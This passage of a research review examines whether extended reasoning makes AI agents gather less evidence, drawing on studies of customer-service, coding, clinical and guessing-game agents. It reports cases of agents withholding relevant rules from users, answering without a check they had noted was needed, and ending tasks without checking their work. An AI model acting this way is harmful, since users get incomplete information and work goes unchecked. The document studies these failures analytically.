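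The compulsory function call lowered success in 11 of 12 comparisons on the retail and airline tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro's success on retail tasks, for example, fell from 67.8% to 37.4%. Written thoughts raised success in seven of 14 comparisons, lowered it in five and made no difference in two, so some of the harm may have come from the function call rather than from thinking. Several of the models, including GPT-5, already reason before they reply, so the prompt may have given them a second round of thinking.

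Li and colleagues attribute the losses to agents telling users less, for example about the available options or the rules for a refund. How much the agents asked is a separate measure. The researchers counted both what agents told users and what they asked in a check on 20 conversations with DeepSeek-V3.1, half of them with thinking switched on. GPT-4.1 and a human expert classified the statements separately.

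| Average per conversation | GPT-4.1's count, off → on | Human's count, off → on |
|---|---|---|
| Statements giving information | 47.8 → 32.5 | 47.1 → 37.8 |
| Requests to the user | 11.2 → 9.0 | 11.0 → 10.1 |

When the agents thought, their requests fell by 20% in one count and 8% in the other. With only ten conversations in each condition, either fall could easily be due to chance. The agents also said less overall, and requests made up a slightly larger share of what they said, rising from 19% to 21% in the human's count. The category includes instructions and requests for confirmation as well as questions meant to fill a gap in the agent's knowledge. These figures are therefore weak evidence that thinking makes agents ask fewer clarifying questions. A better test would give one model the same ambiguous user requests with thinking on and off, and count only questions whose answers could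 change what the agent should do.

Telling and asking are nevertheless connected, because a user can answer usefully only if they understand the choice. In one retail task, a user wanted to cancel only a garden hose from an order, but the shop's rules only let customers cancel whole orders. The thinking agent asked the user to confirm the cancellation without mentioning the rule, and the user agreed. The non-thinking agent explained the rule before asking, and the user decided to keep the order, so only its question revealed what the user wanted. A prompt that told non-thinking agents to disclose more raised their average success by 1.3 to 2.9 points. It also told them to interact actively with the user, so the improvement may not have come from disclosure alone.

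Thinking may also take the place of some interaction in agents that use websites. Li and colleagues cite *Thinking vs. Doing*, a 2025 paper by Shen and colleagues, as finding that web agents interacted less and were less successful in reaching their goals when they thought more. A token limit alone could produce this trade-off.

One of the phone-assistant conversations comes closer to supporting the hypothesis. A user asked when Christmas Day was, but wanted to know how many days were left until then. With thinking off, the agent said that the Wi-Fi was disabled and offered to switch it on and check the date for the current year. The user accepted and asked for the number of days. With thinking on, the agent wrote in its reasoning that it would need to confirm the current year, but then replied that Christmas would fall on December 25, 2025, without checking the year or asking anything, and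 the conversation ended. The year was correct, but the agent had recognized that it needed to confirm it and answered without doing so. Li and colleagues looked for cases in which only the thinking agent failed, so we can't tell from this example how often this happens.

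## What recorded agent runs and reasoning traces show

The phone assistant that wrote that it needed to confirm the year but answered without doing so is only one case. Large collections of recorded runs can show how common such behaviour is, and reasoning traces can show when a model's decision stops changing. But in most of this work, researchers did not control how long the model reasoned, so something else may explain a link between long reasoning and little evidence-seeking.

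### Scoring coding agents for overthinking

Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Danger of Overthinking* that reasoning models tend to think when they should act. They defined overthinking as relying too much on internal reasoning while failing to seek or use essential feedback from the environment. To measure it, they had 19 models try to fix real software bugs from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark and collected about 4,000 runs (4,018 in the abstract, 3,908 in the results).

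Claude 3.5 Sonnet read each run and scored it from 0 to 10, without seeing whether the fix had worked. An agent that kept interacting with its environment scored 0 to 3, and one that relied entirely on its own reasoning scored 8 to 10. The scoring prompt described three patterns. In "analysis paralysis", an agent keeps planning but makes little progress. In "rogue actions", it responds to an error by issuing several actions at once, without waiting to see what each one does. In "premature disengagement", it ends the task without checking its work. Four experts scored 20 runs, and their scores correlated strongly with Claude's.

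Of the three patterns, premature disengagement is the closest to ending the search for evidence too soon. However, the prompt attributes it to either overconfidence or a belief that the task is impossible, and the score combines all three patterns. The score therefore can't separate a direct effect of reasoning from one that works through confidence. It also doesn't measure whether the feedback was useful, since an agent that repeats the same failing command scores 0 as long as it waits for each result.

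Reasoning models had an average score of 3.5, compared with 2.2 for other models. Models with higher scores fixed fewer bugs. Each additional point was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower among reasoning models and about 16 points lower among the others. But the two groups also differ in size and training, and comparisons of more similar models give mixed results.

| Less reasoning | Score | More reasoning | Score |
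|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 to 32 billion parameters | 5.0 | R1-Distill-Qwen, same sizes | 6.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2.31 | QwQ-32B | 2.28 |
| o1, low effort | 2.77 | o1, high effort | 2.43 |

DeepSeek R1 also scored about the same as DeepSeek-V3, the model it was built on. Only the o1 comparison varies reasoning within a single model. As o1's reasoning effort rose, its score fell and the share of bugs it fixed rose from 21.0% to 29.1%. When high-effort o1 could call tools through its native function-calling format, its score fell much further, to 1.05, and its success rate reached 47.7%. Some of the apparent preference for reasoning may therefore have been trouble with the format for actions.

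Higher scores for this behaviour are associated with failure even within one model. Cuadron and colleagues had low-effort o1 attempt each bug twice and kept the attempt with the lower score, which raised the success rate from 21.0% to 27.3%. But failure can also cause the behaviour, because an agent whose fixes keep failing has more occasions to plan at length, act hastily or give up.

### Task difficulty and the length of a run

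Hard tasks make agents reason longer and fail more often, so long reasoning can look harmful even where it helps. In the invented example below, long reasoning raises the success rate by 10 percentage points on both easy and hard tasks.

| Tasks | Successes with short reasoning | Successes with long reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 64 of 80 (80%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| Hard | 4 of 20 (20%) | 24 of 80 (30%) |
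| All | 68 of 100 (68%) | 42 of 100 (42%) |

Over all tasks, the runs with long reasoning succeed 26 points less often, because most of them are attempts at hard tasks.

A similar reversal occurs in real records of how many steps agents take. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) reported that longer and more variable runs often signal failure. Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, tested this on 9,374 runs in which 19 coding agents attempted the same 500 bugs. Each agent's failed runs were longer than its own successful ones, but among different agents' runs on the same bug, the failed runs were shorter.

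The second comparison removes differences in difficulty but mixes agents of different ability, so it doesn't prove that taking more steps helps. How agents used their steps predicted success more consistently than how many they took. Agents that gathered context before editing the code and spent more of their run checking the result succeeded more often. Each agent used much the same strategy on every task, so difficulty is less likely to explain this pattern, though more capable models may simply be more likely to work this way.

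Agents also failed when they had gathered enough evidence. All 19 agents failed on 12 bugs that needed only a small change to one file. The best agent found the right file every time and edited it in 10 of the 12 cases. Mehtiyev and Assunção attribute these failures to gaps in the agents' understanding of how the software fitted together.

### Later coding agents at higher effort

When only the effort setting changed, newer models took more actions at higher effort, which goes against the idea that more reasoning replaces action. Badertdinov and Golubev (2026), in *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, analysed 143,209 runs from 117 models. On a common set of 110 tasks, GPT-5.5 averaged 24.2 actions at medium effort and 43.4 at the highest setting. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 31.3 actions at low effort, then 35.5, 39.8 and 54.4 as effort rose to the highest setting.

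More than half of Claude's additional actions explored or read the code. It reviewed the state of the code after its last edit, with commands such as "git diff", in 66.8% of runs, up from 12.7%. Reviewing its own edits gives the agent less new information than running a test would, but it can still reveal a mistake. Higher effort did not add pointless actions at the end of a run, which suggests that the agent had not merely become slower to finish.

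Raising the effort setting may make a model more thorough in every way, not only lengthen its reasoning. Badertdinov and Golubev also did not test the models with thinking off, examine the reasoning traces, or measure confidence. Their result rules out a general fall in evidence-seeking as effort rises in these two models, but a model that takes more actions overall could still seek less evidence at a given level of confidence.

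As with search rounds, taking fewer actions does not necessarily mean gathering less evidence. GPT-5.6 Sol took 12.8 actions where GPT-5.4 took 24.4, apparently because the newer model does more with each command. Agents can also reach similar success rates in different ways. Badertdinov and Golubev compared 60 pairs of agents whose success rates were within one percentage point of each other. They used six measures, which included the number of actions, the share spent exploring and the number of tests run. In 58 pairs, the two agents clearly differed on at least three of the six.

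Thinking can still make recent models respond worse to feedback. *CCTU* (2026), a benchmark of tool use under complex constraints, found that most models did better with thinking on, but Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 did not. In one case, Claude's first query failed. It adjusted the query and found the answer with thinking off, but with thinking on it changed several settings at once on each attempt and never found a combination that worked. The researchers suggest that long reasoning often makes models more confident in a wrong first solution, though this is an interpretation of selected traces. In this case, the thinking model kept querying but used the feedback poorly.

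### Requesting patient data

Medical cases separate gathering evidence from acting on it more cleanly than bug fixes do, because a doctor has to decide which tests to request before making a diagnosis. Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026), in *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, tested 32 models on 20 difficult blood cancer cases. Each case had three rounds, covering the first outpatient visit, the hospital work-up and long-term treatment planning. At every turn, the model could request one piece of information or commit to a diagnosis and treatment plan.

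| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per case | 7.5 | 4.2 | 1.8 |
| Share of available data obtained | 56.8% | 56.7% | 25.7% |
| Fully correct diagnoses | 48.7% | not given | 41.6% |

In the last round, models left some data unexamined, including genetic results and the patient's response to earlier treatment. Full credit in that round required a precise diagnosis that depended on such data, so the models probably stopped too soon. Models that obtained a larger share of the data tended to be more accurate (correlation 0.69). This correlation may overstate the benefit of requesting data, because a more capable model is likely both to request more and to interpret the results better.

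Braitsch and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4.6 grade the reasoning of the 17 models that exposed full traces, using a 10-point scale for clinical reasoning. In 91.1% of cases the reasoning scored at least 6, the threshold for high quality, while average accuracy across all 32 models was only 56.3%. The paper's abstract describes the reasoning scores as "decorrelated" from accuracy, but its results give a correlation of 0.56, so models with higher reasoning scores tended to be more accurate. A high score still didn't guarantee that a model had gathered enough data, because a trace can explain the available findings well without mentioning a missing test. The grader flagged reasoning errors in only 8.8% of traces, most often because the model had settled for the first plausible explanation.

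In the last round, traces were longer and models made fewer requests, as the hypothesis predicts. But the rounds also differed in many other ways. By round 3, a model had already seen the data from two earlier rounds and had committed to two diagnoses, and the conversation could exceed 10,000 tokens. The benchmark also ended a case after too many wrong requests, and about two-fifths of all requests did not return the item the model had asked for. Both may have discouraged further requests. The study did not vary reasoning while holding the round fixed, so it can't show that longer reasoning reduced the number of requests.

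The researchers also describe the models as anchored to their early diagnoses. When a model's round 1 diagnosis was fully correct, its round 3 diagnosis was fully correct 49% of the time, compared with 34% when the first was wrong or only partly right. That gap could arise without anchoring, because some cases are easier and some models are better. Most of the diagnoses that got worse still named the right disease but lacked the subtype that round 3 required.

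Newer models still leave out steps that a clinical benchmark requires. In *KlinikeBench* (2026), Claude Opus 5 diagnosed 90.7% of cases correctly and covered 89.9% of the required questions, but completed only 44.1% of the required tool use. A model that reaches the right diagnosis without a required step may have skipped something that good practice demands, but it evidently didn't need that step to get the answer. In *MedRoundsQA* (2026), asking more questions after a short interview with the patient hardly improved accuracy, because most of them brought little new information.

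### When a decision stops changing within a trace

If a model settles on an answer early and keeps reasoning, the later reasoning may do little except make the answer look well supported. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, looked for this by interrupting several Qwen3 and gpt-oss models after every sentence of reasoning and making them answer immediately. Roughly half of the reasoning came after the last change of answer. This figure seems to leave out questions on which the answer never changed, so the share across all questions would be higher.

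How early a decision formed depended heavily on the task. The table gives the range across six models or effort settings.

| Task | Answer the same before and throughout reasoning |
|---|---|
| Problems with a numerical answer | 8% to 31% |
| Multiple-choice questions | 50% to 68% |
| Writing a search query | 54% to 88% |
| Choosing one tool from a set | 87% to 99% |

Reasoning often changed the answer to a calculation but almost never the choice of tool. But these models had to search or pick a tool, so the experiment doesn't show when a model decides whether to seek evidence at all. Reasoning must sometimes affect that decision, because switching thinking on changed how often the same Qwen3-8B model retrieved documents and called tools in experiments described earlier.

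Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, applied a similar method to actions. In their game, gpt-oss-20b moved around a small grid to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. They defined commitment as the point after which the model's preferred move no longer changed. In the median decision, this came 49% of the way through the trace. The model seldom announced its choice at that point. When it explicitly stated a decision in the trace, its preference had nearly always settled earlier, typically about 520 tokens before the statement.

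The model changed its preferred move six times on average before settling, so it did not stick with its first guess, contrary to the lock-in model's assumption. It also settled without learning much more about its situation. When asked about the state of the grid, it was 82.8% accurate before commitment and 83.0% accurate afterwards, while its uncertainty fell slightly. Only 14 of 682 changes in the preferred move coincided with one of its answers about the current state becoming correct or incorrect.

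Reasoning after the last change is not necessarily wasted, because researchers can identify that change only in hindsight, and the model might still have found a mistake. Like the test in the earlier worked example, further reasoning can be worth doing even if it usually confirms the decision. However, Datta and colleagues found that a monitor trained to predict when the answer had settled could cut about 500 tokens per question from Qwen3-4B's reasoning, with a loss of less than 2% in accuracy, so on average, much of the later reasoning was unnecessary.

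A model with a settled preference may still respond to new information. Okcu and colleagues interrupted the reasoning and added one sentence claiming that the model's second choice was correct. Even when the model gave its first choice a probability of at least 95%, it switched in 62.5% of cases. A bare claim is not evidence, so this may show suggestibility more than openness to correction. The model could also see the whole grid at every step, so it had nothing to look up. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a model that has settled on an action becomes less likely to seek evidence, which would have to be true for the hypothesis to hold.

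### Settled behaviour across repeated runs

Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, looked for signs of early commitment in agents that did have evidence to find. They gave Llama-3.1-70B, working in the ReAct loop, 100 questions from HotpotQA and ran each question ten times. At the end of the fourth step, they recorded the model's internal activations and measured how similar these were across the runs of a question:

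$$\text{Sim} = \binom{n}{2}^{-1}\sum_{i<j}\cos(\mathbf{h}_i,\mathbf{h}_j),$$

where $n$ is the number of runs and $\mathbf{h}_i$ the list of activations in run $i$. The cosine is 1 when two lists point in the same direction, so a high average means that separate runs have arrived at nearly the same internal state.

The more similar a question's activations were, the less its runs went on to vary in number of steps (correlation −0.35). The association also appeared in two other models and on a different benchmark. A monitor given three partial runs of a question could predict fairly well whether the agent's behaviour would vary.

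Much of this association arises because runs that retrieve the same documents have similar activations and behave alike. The similarity of the retrieved text predicted the variation in length better than the activations did (correlation −0.63). Once Mehta and Datta accounted for it, the association with the activations was 0.09, which was not statistically significant. The original association also appeared only on easy questions. On hard ones, where stopping too soon would matter most, it was −0.02.

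The measure doesn't distinguish justified from premature commitment. Average similarity was 0.90 on questions the agent usually answered correctly and 0.93 on questions to which it repeatedly gave the same wrong answer, and chance could easily explain the difference. To call a commitment premature, researchers would have to show that the agent passed up evidence that would have changed its answer. Comparing activations across runs can't show that.

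They also tried to induce commitment by adding, after the third step, either an instruction to commit to a strategy or a neutral passage of the same length. Behaviour was 28% less variable with the instruction than with the neutral passage. It was also 15% less variable than the ordinary agent's, but that difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Accuracy was 90.8% with the instruction, 90.2% with the neutral passage and 92.3% with neither, so the instruction had no clear effect on accuracy, at least on questions the agent mostly got right anyway. Llama-3.1-70B is not a reasoning model and the experiment did not vary the length of its reasoning, so the result concerns commitment in general, not the effect of extended reasoning.

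### Asking after only one candidate remains

Some agents don't commit to an answer even when the evidence has settled the question. In *When Seeing Is not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) had models that can process images play a guessing game called GuessBench. The model sees eight pictures, one of which is the target, and may ask up to ten yes-or-no questions before naming it. Three questions are enough if each one halves the remaining candidates.

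When the answers had ruled out all but one picture, the models often went on asking. Liu and colleagues rescored four models from the Qwen2.5-VL family as if each had stopped at that point and named the remaining picture. Their scores rose by an average of 51.7%, with smaller gains for larger models. The score combines accuracy $A$ with two rewards for brevity, $R$ and $P$:

$$S = A\cdot\frac{1 + R + P}{3}.$$

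Cutting a game from ten questions to three would raise this score by about 40% at the same accuracy. The average gain was larger, so some of it probably came from additional correct answers. In those games the models had asked enough questions to identify the target but then named a different picture or none, so they failed to use the evidence as well as failing to stop. The estimate depends on another model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which used the answers to work out which pictures were still possible and may have made mistakes.

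Thinking reduced the problem. In every model family that Liu and colleagues compared, the thinking mode found more targets with fewer questions. The Kimi-VL and Qwen3-VL comparisons used separately trained versions, while the InternVL3.5 models switched modes through a prompt. The thinking models sought less evidence, as did the trained search agents described earlier, but here accuracy rose. At least some of the non-thinking models' questions were useless because the answer was already determined. The researchers did not record confidence, so the thinking models may have stopped earlier because they recognized that only one picture was left, or because they needed less certainty before answering.
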